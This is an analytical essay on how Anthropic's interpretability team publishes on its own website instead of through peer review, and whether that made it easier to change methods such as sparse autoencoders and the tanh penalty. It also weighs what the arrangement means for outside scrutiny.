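# Self-publishing on transformer-circuits.pub and changes of method in Anthropic's interpretability research

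## The site, the team and the methods it has used

The Transformer Circuits Thread, at transformer-circuits.pub, is the website where Anthropic's interpretability team has published its main research since December 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude language models. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The team practises mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse engineer a trained network by finding the parts that produce its behaviour and describing how they fit together. A transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out a recognisable task. The team, not an outside editor or referee, decides what goes on the site. Over the same five years, the team has changed its main methods several times. It tried redesigning networks to make their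 parts easier to read, then trained second networks to sort a model's activity into concepts, and has lately trained Claude to describe its internal state in words.

The team is small, though large for its field. In April 2024 it had 17 members, after hiring ten people in 2023, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. On its current web page, Anthropic says that the team's early work mapped mechanisms and that its present work increasingly applies the methods to real models, partly to catch unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

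### From a journal to a website

The site grew out of Distill, an online machine learning journal that, by its own dating, operated from 2016 to 2021. Distill had referees like other journals, but it published web pages instead of PDFs, often with interactive diagrams. It warned authors that an article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

In March 2020 Chris Olah, an editor of the journal Distill, and several colleagues at OpenAI began a series there called Circuits. They proposed to study InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time. As an experiment in format, the series carried short articles instead of full papers, with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields, and anyone interested could join the discussion in an open chat channel. Distill asked readers to treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research.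 It largely let people who had already written for the series choose the articles, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. So authors had already taken over much of the editors' role in deciding what to publish before Anthropic had its own site.

The series ran until April 2021. On 2 July of that year the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. Distill (2021) gave burnout among its volunteers as one reason, and attributed the burnout to conflicts built into the job. Editors had spent 50 hours or more improving some early articles and then had to accept or reject the people they had been helping. Some critics saw articles by the editors themselves as a kind of corruption, so the journal held several back. The editors had also stopped believing the journal's founding theory, that a journal's name would make institutions take unusual formats seriously.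 For most articles they now recommended self-publication, which "can move very fast", doesn't require a journal with a suitable scope, and lets the author choose the format. Their model was David Ha, a machine-learning researcher who, with his collaborators, had published articles such as *World Models* on purpose-built websites.

Olah was one of the four people who drafted that notice, and five months later his team at Anthropic followed its advice. In the short "About" text of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team explained that it thought interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles, that it would previously have submitted to Distill, and that with Distill on hiatus it was "taking a page from David Ha's approach of simply creating websites". It gave almost no other reasons, and neither text mentions changes of method. If self-publishing made such changes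 easier, that was a by-product of a decision the team explained on other grounds.

The team's version also differs from Ha's in that it belongs to one organisation, Anthropic. The Distill editors liked one-off sites partly because they were neutral, and worried that co-authors from elsewhere would feel less comfortable if an article appeared on one organisation's site. Transformer-circuits.pub has its own address and design, and the team left open the possibility of collaborating with other institutions, but Anthropic's own page links to it under the label "Team blog".

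### What the site carries, and who checks it

The long papers look like journal articles, with an abstract, affiliations, a date and a statement of who did what, and many have interactive diagrams. The site also lists research notes, essays on single topics and a few posts from Anthropic's separate alignment blog, as the copy of its feed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* shows.

In May 2023 the team began publishing the Circuits Updates, a looser format for preliminary results. Some of these were points that the team thought it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about", according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023). In later issues, the team asks readers to treat the contents as they would a colleague talking for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The contents vary. The April 2024 issue has a detailed recipe for training one of the team's tools, a proposal for a different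 training objective that the team had tried only briefly, a summary of other groups' papers, some job openings, and a short essay on caloric, the fluid that physicists once took heat to be. In the essay, Tom Henighan argued that a wrong theory can still yield lasting results, and that the team's own central hypothesis might well turn out to be such a theory. Other issues are much shorter, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June of that year, has a single item.

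The site has also offered tools since its first month, when the team posted exercises, informal video talks and PySvelte, a code library for interactive diagrams. The team described a second tool, Garcon, which it uses to inspect large models. Later papers came with a notebook for reproducing some of their figures, or with the code for their interactive displays. Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, so outsiders who want to try the team's methods have to use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

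The team's description of the project names no editor and gives no procedure for accepting work, though there is some evidence of checking inside the company. The items in the April 2024 update list only their authors, but by July 2025 a piece by Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) carried the note "edited by Adam Jermyn", and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for October credits Jermyn and Joshua Batson as editors of one item. Both work on the team. The Distill editors thought that comments from colleagues were often faster and more useful than a referee's report. But colleagues tend to share a team's assumptions, so they are probably more likely to catch a muddled argument or a bad control experiment than a mistake in the approach they all use.

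### Neurons, features and the tools for finding them

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. A **neuron** is one unit in a layer. It combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, called its activation. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits series, describes neurons in InceptionV1 that fire at curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles.

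A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. A single neuron may represent a feature, such as a curve at a certain angle, but often a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". The direction that separates "man" from "woman" behaves like a feature for gender.

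No definition of a feature satisfies everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions but did not firmly commit to any. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) still called the notion fuzzy in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. There is therefore no list of a model's true features to check a method's output against, so both the team's reasons for dropping a method and an outsider's reasons for doubting one usually rest on indirect measures.

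A **polysemantic neuron** responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example in InceptionV1 fires at cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to read because the ambiguities multiply. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible ones.

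**Superposition** is the hypothesis that such neurons exist because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy version in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Each neuron helps represent two unrelated concepts, although each pair represents only one. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, since two at once would interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do this. They gave a network five features to store in only two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When the features were mostly inactive, it stored more of them, which caused some interference.

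How far large networks rely on superposition is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who had also helped to draft Distill's hiatus notice, published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on its own website. It argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Other work from 2026 points in a similar direction. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned features that were supposed to replace them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the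 model's output. They found it adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, however, worried in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. The toy demonstration still holds, since it concerns what networks can do, but it is now doubtful whether superposition explains the famous examples, and some of the motive for the tools that come next is doubtful too.

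If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network trained to do this. It converts the activity at one point in the model into a long list of candidate features, then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. Training pushes it to rebuild the activity accurately while keeping only a few features active at a time. People or other models then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In the June 2026 update, for instance, the team described a model that had wrongly answered "95" when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE, which reads one word or word fragment at a time, mostly found features related to digits and arithmetic. A variant that averaged the activity over the whole answer found a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

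An SAE shows what is present at one point in a model, but not how the model got there. A related tool, the **transcoder**, takes a layer's input and is trained to reproduce its output, also using a few active features. If a layer receives activity standing for Dallas and sends out activity standing for Texas, an SAE placed after the layer would list "Texas". A transcoder replaces the layer's neurons, so a researcher can follow the path from Dallas to Texas. However, it only approximates the original layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) substituted their best transcoder for the corresponding parts of a small language model. The combination picked the same next word or fragment as the original model in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones.

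An **attribution graph** is a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced one particular output. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin", and a shortcut that skipped the "Texas" step. Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers then tested the real model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and put in the "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step in this sentence, but the method is much less reliable in general. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from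 those successes.

### How peer review works in machine learning

Most research in the field goes through conferences. At a large one such as NeurIPS, authors submit an anonymous paper by a fixed deadline, and the organisers assign it to several referees, usually researchers who have their own papers under review. The referees write reports and give scores, the authors have a short time to reply, and a senior referee recommends a decision. The process takes some months, and the conference rejects most submissions. Conferences also host workshops, where the review is lighter. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early SAE paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues outside Anthropic, appeared at one of these workshops. Journals have no submission deadline. An editor picks the referees and may send the paper back for revision more than once before deciding.

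Anthropic's researchers sometimes publish in peer-reviewed journals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field whose many authors include Batson and Jack Lindsey, appeared in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal that publishes its referees' reports.

Machine-learning researchers usually post a manuscript on arXiv, a server that does not referee papers, around the time they submit it to a conference. Elhage and colleagues posted their paper there as well as on the team's site. Anthropic's practice therefore differs little from that of other groups when a result first appears. Over the following months, however, other groups have to answer referees, run the extra experiments they ask for, and perhaps resubmit elsewhere, while Anthropic's team can move on.

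The benefits of those months of review are a matter of opinion. Distill's editors granted that review can stop errors and irreproducible results, save readers' time by filtering papers, give junior researchers feedback they might not otherwise get, and push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism. But they doubted that journals were an effective way to get these benefits, and were unsure how many errors referees catch. In their experience, reviewers worked far harder when they felt that the review mattered to the research community and that others would see it as a scientific contribution. The editors had first-hand knowledge of the system, but they were also explaining why they had given up running part of it, and they offered impressions instead of measurements.

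### Two questions, and what would answer them

When a team changes its methods, it can lose time, have to write off work and damage the reputation it has staked on the old approach. If self-publishing made such changes easier for this team, one would expect it to move to another method soon after its first doubts, announce its reversals itself, and spend little effort defending a method it is about to leave. In June 2022 the team published a paper on SoLU, a change to network design meant to make more neurons understandable. In April 2024, in a notice about a new working group, Olah and Jermyn remarked that they "ultimately believe it wasn't the right approach to that specific problem". They acknowledged the reversal openly and briefly, but this was 22 months after the paper, and they could have written the same remark on a blog if the paper had been refereed. Showing that self-publishing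 helped would require comparing the team with other teams or with what it would otherwise have done.

The other question is whether self-publishing helped or hindered outside scrutiny, meaning replication, criticism or refereeing by people who do not work for the team. The relevant evidence is which errors came to light, whether the team or an outsider found them, how long that took, and whether anyone corrected the paper or changed course as a result. A short list of errors could mean that the work was careful or that few people were able to check it. By the team's estimate, only about 33 people outside Anthropic worked full time in the field in April 2024, and none of them could download Claude.

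## The argument from incentives: why skipping peer review could make change cheaper or dearer

What researchers gain or lose by announcing a change of mind can suggest what to look for in the record, but it cannot show what Anthropic's team did. The incentives plausibly work in both directions. Self-publishing removes several things that make a method hard to drop, but it also removes some of the pressure to find out that a method should be dropped.

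### Waiting for referees

Skipping peer review most obviously saves time. A team that submits a paper may spend months answering questions about a method it has already begun to doubt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, three of them listed at Anthropic, appeared as a preprint on 27 January 2025. The reviewed version came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September, between seven and eight months later. That gap is an upper limit on how long the review took, because some of the time may have passed before the survey was submitted to the journal.

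The team published a new method on its own site and began amending it in a shorter span. Ameisen and colleagues published circuit tracing on 27 March 2025, together with the companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues. Between 28 April and 7 August, according to the dates in Anthropic's feed, the team published notes that extended the method, proposed replacing one of its parts or examined how it can fail. The last of these notes came 19 weeks after the method.

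Peer review explains little of this contrast. The survey was public as a preprint on 27 January, and its authors could have posted a correction a month later without a referee's approval. Two of them, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, published work on circuit tracing between the preprint and the journal version. The survey was an easy case, though, since researchers elsewhere handled its correspondence and a list of open problems doesn't commit anyone to a method. Still, delay alone is a weak argument for self-publishing, because preprints had removed most of that delay before the site existed.

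Posting a preprint doesn't remove the work of peer review. Distill's editors complained that authors have the most at stake in the process but little control over it, and that editors and referees don't share their wish to move quickly. They also pointed out that thousands of papers each have an audience of only a handful of researchers, the same people journals ask to review them. Interpretability is a small field, so when its few qualified outsiders write confidential reports, they have less time to try to reproduce results in public.

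### Small results and provisional labels

Conference referees judge whether a paper is a contribution, and a new method that works about as well as the old one seldom looks like one. Authors therefore have a reason to present each result as a success or leave it out. They also have to fit the main text within a page limit, often about nine pages, and caveats and dead ends are the easiest things to cut or move to an appendix.

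A team with its own site can publish such results as they are. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Chris Olah and three colleagues proposed training SAEs to find features whose effects on the model's output are sparse, as well as their activity. They tried this briefly on a one-layer model and found features that seemed about as good as the usual ones. They considered the result inconclusive, did not expect to return to it for some months, and suggested that someone else might like to pursue it. A referee would have been right to reject this as a paper, but it took little work to write as a note and did not commit anyone to defending a position.

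Another item in that issue replaced the team's own published recipe for training SAEs, which was less than seven months old. Tom Conerly and colleagues reported that the old recipe, when used to train SAEs with large numbers of features, often produced many features that never activated or many near-duplicates. They also admitted that they had not tested every change separately and had aimed only to lower the training loss, which was not their ultimate goal. They would probably have had to address both limitations to pass peer review, and other groups would have kept using the old recipe in the meantime.

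The lab-meeting label on the updates, which Anthropic still used in June 2026, should also make it easier to change methods. Researchers risk little embarrassment by dropping an idea they presented as tentative. But the label contrasts the updates with "a mature paper", and the team published its best-known methods in long papers, so the label protects researchers least where a reversal would be most embarrassing. It may also weaken outside criticism, because any mistake found in an update is in work that was presented as unfinished.

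In a note on caloric in Anthropic's April 2024 issue, Tom Henighan was similarly modest about the theory behind the SAEs. Physicists once thought heat was caloric, a fluid that repelled itself, which accounted quite well for the flow of heat from hot things to cold ones. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used the theory to analyse steam engines, and the Carnot cycle he developed is still the basis of heat-engine theory. Henighan concluded that interpretability's first theories will probably be wrong too, and that designing experiments to show this will be a central challenge. Henighan wrote that using the superposition hypothesis would not be pointless even if experiments later disproved it.

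A team that has written that a false theory can be useful can abandon superposition later without contradicting itself. The note came less than a month before the team's large SAE study of Claude 3 Sonnet, so it was not an excuse made after the fact. But the same reasoning can justify keeping the theory, because evidence that a theory is false is no longer a sufficient reason to stop using it. Caloric is also a flattering comparison, chosen because it led to progress. Many wrong theories did not, and their supporters could have made the same argument at the time.

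### Evidence that a referee might not accept

Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay the team posted in March 2024, contains a deeper argument for doing without referees, although it does not discuss peer review. Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability lacks the measurements that everyone understands in mature sciences, and that even the idea that a model has "features" is open to debate. A single number can therefore badly mislead. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look nothing alike when plotted. They accuse some papers in and around the field of defining a metric and measuring it rigorously without ever establishing that it tracks the property of interest.

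The team had made a version of this mistake with tanh regularisation, a different way of penalising an SAE for using many features at once. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers only realised they were misleading when they inspected the features themselves.

According to Olah and Jermyn, one reason to rely on such numbers is that they are "defensible", since someone who presents data in a familiar format is at worst still doing science. This point can be extended to peer review, because authors most often have to defend their work to referees. Authors who expect referees will tend to choose measures that referees recognise, and may keep a failing method longer because its scores are good. In the tanh case, looking at the features showed that the scores were misleading.

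Instead of a standard metric, Olah and Jermyn recommend looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. They write that the drawing would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

That is true if the question is whether cells exist. But the decision to keep or drop a method usually depends on how often it works, and judging that requires knowing about the unmentioned specimens. The attribution graph for Dallas and Austin would look just as striking if the method succeeded on nine prompts in ten instead of about one in four. The researchers published the success rate, but nobody outside the team could have required them to.

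Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work. Their example is saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a network. Some look richly structured, but most of the structure comes from the original image. A sceptical referee's job is to ask whether a pattern could have come from somewhere else. So although the essay gives good reasons to distrust review by checklist, it gives equally good reasons to want a reader who doesn't already believe the result.

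### Testing a favoured assumption

A team can test its own assumptions. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Jack Lindsey raised a worry about SAEs that a hostile referee might have raised, which is that the features make sense to people but the model may not use them. Lindsey took a small four-layer model, set individual features to zero or doubled them, and compared how much worse the model became at predicting text with the effect of random changes of the same size. Lindsey judged this control too easy, since a random change might land somewhere unimportant, and added a harder one. The preliminary results suggested that the model responds to features more than chance would predict.

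No referee asked for this test, so it is good evidence that the team did not need one to notice the problem. But Lindsey also chose the model, the controls and when to stop. A referee with the same worry could have refused to pass the next SAE paper until someone had repeated the test on a large model, while colleagues can only press for it.

### Sunk cost

A **sunk cost** is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. In principle it should not affect later decisions, but Arkes and Blumer (1985) showed in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* that it often does. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that conventional radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the budget anyway. Other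 students faced the same rival but had spent nothing, and only 10 of 60 wanted to start the project. In another experiment, students who imagined they had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who had not.

Arkes and Blumer attributed the sunk-cost effect to a wish not to appear wasteful. If they were right, publishing work on a prominent website should make it harder to abandon. A paper there is public, carries the company's name, and may contain interactive diagrams that took weeks to build. Distill's editors thought the main obstacle to such articles was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill they required, rather than the lack of a journal. Anthropic's team chose self-publishing largely so that it could use this labor-intensive format, and the more work a paper takes, the harder it should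 be to give up. Some of that work carries over, since software for browsing features can probably be used with the next method too.

Results from scenarios about imaginary planes may not fully apply to research, because researchers mostly invest time rather than money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the sunk cost effect is the same for both. Among 821 American adults, they found a weaker effect for time than for money in one scenario, and clear effects for both in another, where participants chose between projects.

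Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated a classic 1976 experiment in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Their 400 participants divided $20 million between two parts of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment. When that investment had gone badly, people who had chosen it themselves gave that part $8.4 million on average, while people who had inherited the choice gave it $7.0 million. Bad results made people more committed in the 1976 study but less committed in the replication. If researchers behave similarly, a team would probably be somewhat slow to leave its own method but would still take its failures into account.

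These effects aren't specific to self-publishing, because a refereed paper also has sunk costs, including months of revision and an acceptance that researchers can list on a CV. Which kind of paper creates the stronger attachment depends on how much effort each took to write and publish, and these experiments can't settle that.

Changing method can also mean that a team's work is read and cited less. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work and found that the impact of new papers declined steeply with distance. Their main analysis covered 25.8 million papers. According to Nature Asia's summary, large moves went with papers that were harder to publish, drew fewer citations and less often reached the top 5% by citations. A team with its own site avoids the difficulty of getting published, but readers may still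 ignore the result. For Anthropic's team the whole penalty is probably modest, because switching between ways of finding features is a small move compared with changing fields.

### Who fills the file drawer

The **file-drawer problem** is that researchers leave some studies unreported, so the published record is a biased sample of the work done. Robert Rosenthal's *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979) described an extreme version, in which no real effects exist and journals publish only the studies that reach significance by chance. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so about one study in 20 would be published and the other 19 would stay in file drawers at the lab.

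Supporters of self-publishing can reasonably say that it helps null results get published, since no editor can reject them. But null results also go unpublished because authors never write up disappointing work, and on their own site authors alone decide what appears. A reader who counts ten admitted failures cannot tell whether the team had twelve or two hundred. The ten are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because it is much easier to report that a training trick didn't help than to report that last year's main paper rested on a mistake. Authors can easily put off the more serious admission or make it in passing. The team gave its brief verdict on SoLU in passing, and the tanh mistake appeared as an illustration in an essay on method.

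Peer review does not have to make this worse. Petrov and colleagues published their study as a registered report, a format in which referees assess the plan and accept it in principle before the researchers collect data. A disappointing result then can't count against publication, and outsiders know that the study exists. The format suits studies that test a definite hypothesis, and Olah and Jermyn would object that interpretability often doesn't yet know which hypotheses to consider. That objection is fair for exploratory work, but it is less persuasive once a team has a tool and says what the tool is good for, because someone can then write down in advance what would count as failure.

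### Where the two cases predict different things

A team could change its methods and publish some failures in either case, so the timing of its publications is more informative than either fact. If changing methods was easy, the team should have published few large papers relying on a method after first publishing a serious doubt about it. If concern for reputation and past work made the team reluctant to change, doubts should have accumulated in short notes while the long papers kept relying on the method. The dates on the site provide a test, although the team may have had its doubts long before it published them.

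The kind of failure reported on the site matters more than the number. If skipping peer review makes it easier to change methods, the site should contain frank reports of failures in central methods, with enough data for a reader to judge them. Selective reporting would instead produce many small disappointments from side projects and training details, and only passing remarks about problems with anything that brought the team attention. Checking this means sorting the site's negative results by how much of the team's work and reputation depended on what failed.

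Who finds the serious faults should also help show whether informal checking by colleagues is an adequate substitute for review. If it is, the team should usually have published the faults first. If it isn't, outsiders using released code or open-weight models should have found problems that an ordinary referee would have asked about, such as a missing comparison with a simpler method.

Other teams saw much of the same evidence against the same tools. If self-publishing made Anthropic quicker to drop them, groups that submit to conferences should have kept using them for longer. If those groups dropped them just as quickly, the cause is probably something all the groups share, such as the evidence itself or the pace of the field. Even this comparison is imperfect, because researchers who submit to conferences also write blog posts and may announce a change of mind there first.

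## What the site published from 2021 to 2026, and how much of it was failure

The team published at least 56 items on its site between December 2021 and early December 2026. Anthropic's feed, which runs to 6 July 2026, lists 54 of them, not counting a link to the old Distill series. The other two are an October Circuits Update and a 3 December post about the team's priorities. The team may have published more after 6 July, so the figures for 2026 are minimums.

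| Year | Long papers | Preliminary notes | Circuits Updates | Essays and statements | Tools and teaching | Cross-posts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 15 | 9 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 56 |

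The team at first labelled items as papers, notes or infrastructure, but nothing newer than March 2022 has a label in Anthropic's March 2024 index, so sorting them takes some judgement. An informal piece counts as an essay if it mainly argues and as a note if it mainly reports experiments. The feed describes five of the nine notes as preliminary or as progress reports. The other four, published in July and August 2025, each cover one technical point about circuit tracing, so they are more like the other notes than the long papers. One note, from October 2024, compared using SAE features to detect harmful content with the simpler method of using the model's raw activations.

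Moving a few items between columns would not change the pattern. In 2021 and 2022, four of the nine items were long papers and none was a short report of results. In 2024 and 2025, 24 of the 32 items were updates and notes. The team ran its own site for 17 months before using it for small, unfinished results, so the site made publishing them possible but evidently wasn't enough by itself. The team's growth in 2023 may have mattered as much, because more people produce more results that are too small for a paper.

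### A monthly series that was rarely monthly

Anthropic introduced the Circuits Updates as "these monthly updates" in August and September 2025, but by October it had dropped the word "monthly" from the introduction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also called them monthly when it credited them as the inspiration for a progress update of its own.

The team published twenty issues in the 42 months from May 2023 to October 2026, slightly less than one every two months. It kept a monthly pace at times, the longest run being from July to November 2025. But it twice went just over six months without publishing an issue, from 18 July 2023 to 23 January 2024 and from 26 November 2025 to 1 June 2026.

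The team published its first long SAE paper during the first of those gaps, and papers on emotion concepts and on translating Claude's internal state into language during the second. In May 2024, the large study of Claude 3 Sonnet appeared instead of an update, as did the circuit tracing papers in March 2025. Three separate notes replaced the updates in the last three months of 2024. The most likely explanation is that the same people write both the updates and the papers, and skip updates when a big paper is due. If so, the team was least likely to write up small failures promptly when it was finishing its most prominent work.

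The issues also shrank. The April 2024 issue has nine items, and the April 2025 issue has three. Until July 2025, an issue's description in the feed was usually "a collection of small updates". From August 2025 it was usually "a small update" or "a short update", and six of the seven issues since then have had a single item.

Two of the three issues from 2026 summarise projects from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the full accounts are elsewhere. In October, Anthropic used three paragraphs to describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a technique from its July 2026 paper for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. The experiments are in a post on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and the fellows released their code and an interactive demonstration on other sites.

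This change probably affects whether failures get reported, because a disappointing experiment can easily fill a few paragraphs in a collection of nine items but is a less obvious choice for an issue's only item.

### The lab-meeting disclaimer

Each update opens with a two-part notice, worded the same in October 2026 as in April 2024. In the first part, which dates from the first issue in May 2023, the team says that some items are emerging strands of research, on which it expects to publish more in the coming months, and others are minor points. In the second, the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

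The comparison to a lab meeting is a reasonable guide to how far to trust the results. A researcher might try out a colleague's suggestion from a lab meeting but wouldn't normally cite it as established. The comparison is less apt in that people at a lab meeting can ask how many times the speaker ran the experiment and can look at the data afterwards. Readers outside Anthropic mostly can't, so they have less information for judging a result.

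The notice also applies equally to everything in an issue, from a careful blind comparison to a suggestion that someone tried for an afternoon. Readers can't tell from it which items the team means to pursue, though this sometimes becomes clear later. In June 2024 the team wrote that its ways of evaluating SAEs didn't measure what it cared about and that it wanted to work on this, and it published new evaluations ten weeks later. But no later title or description in the feed mentions the April 2024 proposal to train SAEs on features' effects. The team may have used the idea in other work or dropped it without saying so, and ideas dropped that way are never published as negative results.

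### Sorting the contents

The seven issues for April, June and August 2024, April 2025, and May, June and October 2026 are enough for a rough count. They cover both the early collections and the recent single notes, but they are not a random sample. They contain 20 items, counting each round-up of other groups' papers as one.

This section sorts each item by its main conclusion, as its authors put it. A result is positive if the method did roughly what they hoped and negative if it didn't. It is mixed if the method worked on one test or set of cases and failed on another. A dropped idea is one the team announces it has given up. A tip is practical advice or an explanation of a technique.

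| Kind of item | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 6 | how SAE training scales; whether models respond to features; two comparisons of SAE designs; what a feature connects to; the improved Jacobian lens |
| Mixed result | 4 | features that explain themselves; a refusal the graph could not explain; very active features; SAEs trained on whole turns |
| Negative result | 0 | |
| Dropped idea | 0 | |
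| Unfinished idea offered to others | 1 | training SAEs on features' effects |
| Tip | 3 | a training recipe; an algorithm for isolating paths; two ways to test features |
| Not research results | 6 | jobs and careers; a new working group; an essay; summaries of other groups' papers |

Four of the 14 items about research report a substantial failure alongside a success, and none reports only a failure. SoLU and the tanh penalty for SAEs don't count as dropped ideas, because they appear only in items about other topics.

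The count depends heavily on the rule. The two comparisons of SAE designs count as positive because the new designs worked, but those designs came from other groups and beat the team's own standard SAE. Someone counting setbacks for the team's methods would reclassify both, raising the count to six out of 14. The sample also leaves out the February 2024 issue, which had the original report on tanh. That report is the closest to a plain negative result among the known items, although the failure didn't last.

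### The tanh penalty fails, then recovers

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how few features are active on average and how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original. A standard SAE limits the number of active features by penalizing their total strength. This penalty also causes shrinkage, meaning the features come out weaker than they should and the rebuilt activity is less accurate.

In February 2024 the team reported on a tanh penalty, which levels off as a feature gets stronger. It gave a better trade-off between the two measures, but the researchers abandoned it because many of the features were active very often and made no sense to them.

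Over the following months, other researchers proposed two designs that also reduce shrinkage. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a top-k SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. In its June 2024 update, Anthropic tested whether these designs improved the trade-off and whether they had the same fault as tanh.

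The gated and top-k SAEs did improve it, although the team had spent much less effort on tuning them than on its standard SAE. They also produced more features that were active very often, meaning on more than one in 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The standard SAE had 360 such features. A gated SAE with about the same average number of active features had 4,998, and a top-k SAE with 50 active features had 8,076. Even a top-k SAE with 20 active features had 2,855.

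To find out whether the features still made sense, researchers scored 100 of them by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and at examples from seven bands of activation. They then gave it up to five points for how consistent the pattern was and up to five for how complex it was. They left out the weakest activations because these looked different in each design and would have revealed which SAE a feature came from. They found no discernible difference between the SAEs. In an automatic test on 200 to 250 features from each of four SAEs, the new designs did as well as a standard SAE that was much less accurate at rebuilding the activity.

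A hundred features is too few to reveal a small difference, and the team acknowledged that its error bars were probably too narrow, since a couple of unintelligible features could shift the result a lot. It also found a clear failure in a top-k SAE with 100 active features, where dozens of features fired on more than one token in ten and were largely uninterpretable. The team concluded that it should use fewer active features, and added that tanh might not have been as bad as it had thought. In the same issue, a summary of other groups' work still gives tanh as an example of an abandoned method.

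By the August issue the original problem had gone. Anthropic compared six kinds of SAE, most with about 260,000 features, using tests in which Claude 3 Haiku had to predict what would activate a feature. In one test, Haiku was shown texts that had activated a feature and had to pick which of two nearly identical sentences would also activate it. The newer designs beat the standard one but scored too closely to rank against each other. SAEs trained with the tanh penalty now had about as many very active features as the other new designs, and these features were about as easy to interpret. The researchers guessed that their new training recipe from April had fixed the problem, but they did not run experiments to find out which change was responsible.

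They had also chosen their measures partly because scores on them rose as the training loss fell. This was a sensible way to weed out noisy measures, since earlier experience suggested that a lower loss meant better features. But it may also make the measures less likely to catch features getting worse while the numbers improve, which was the original complaint about tanh.

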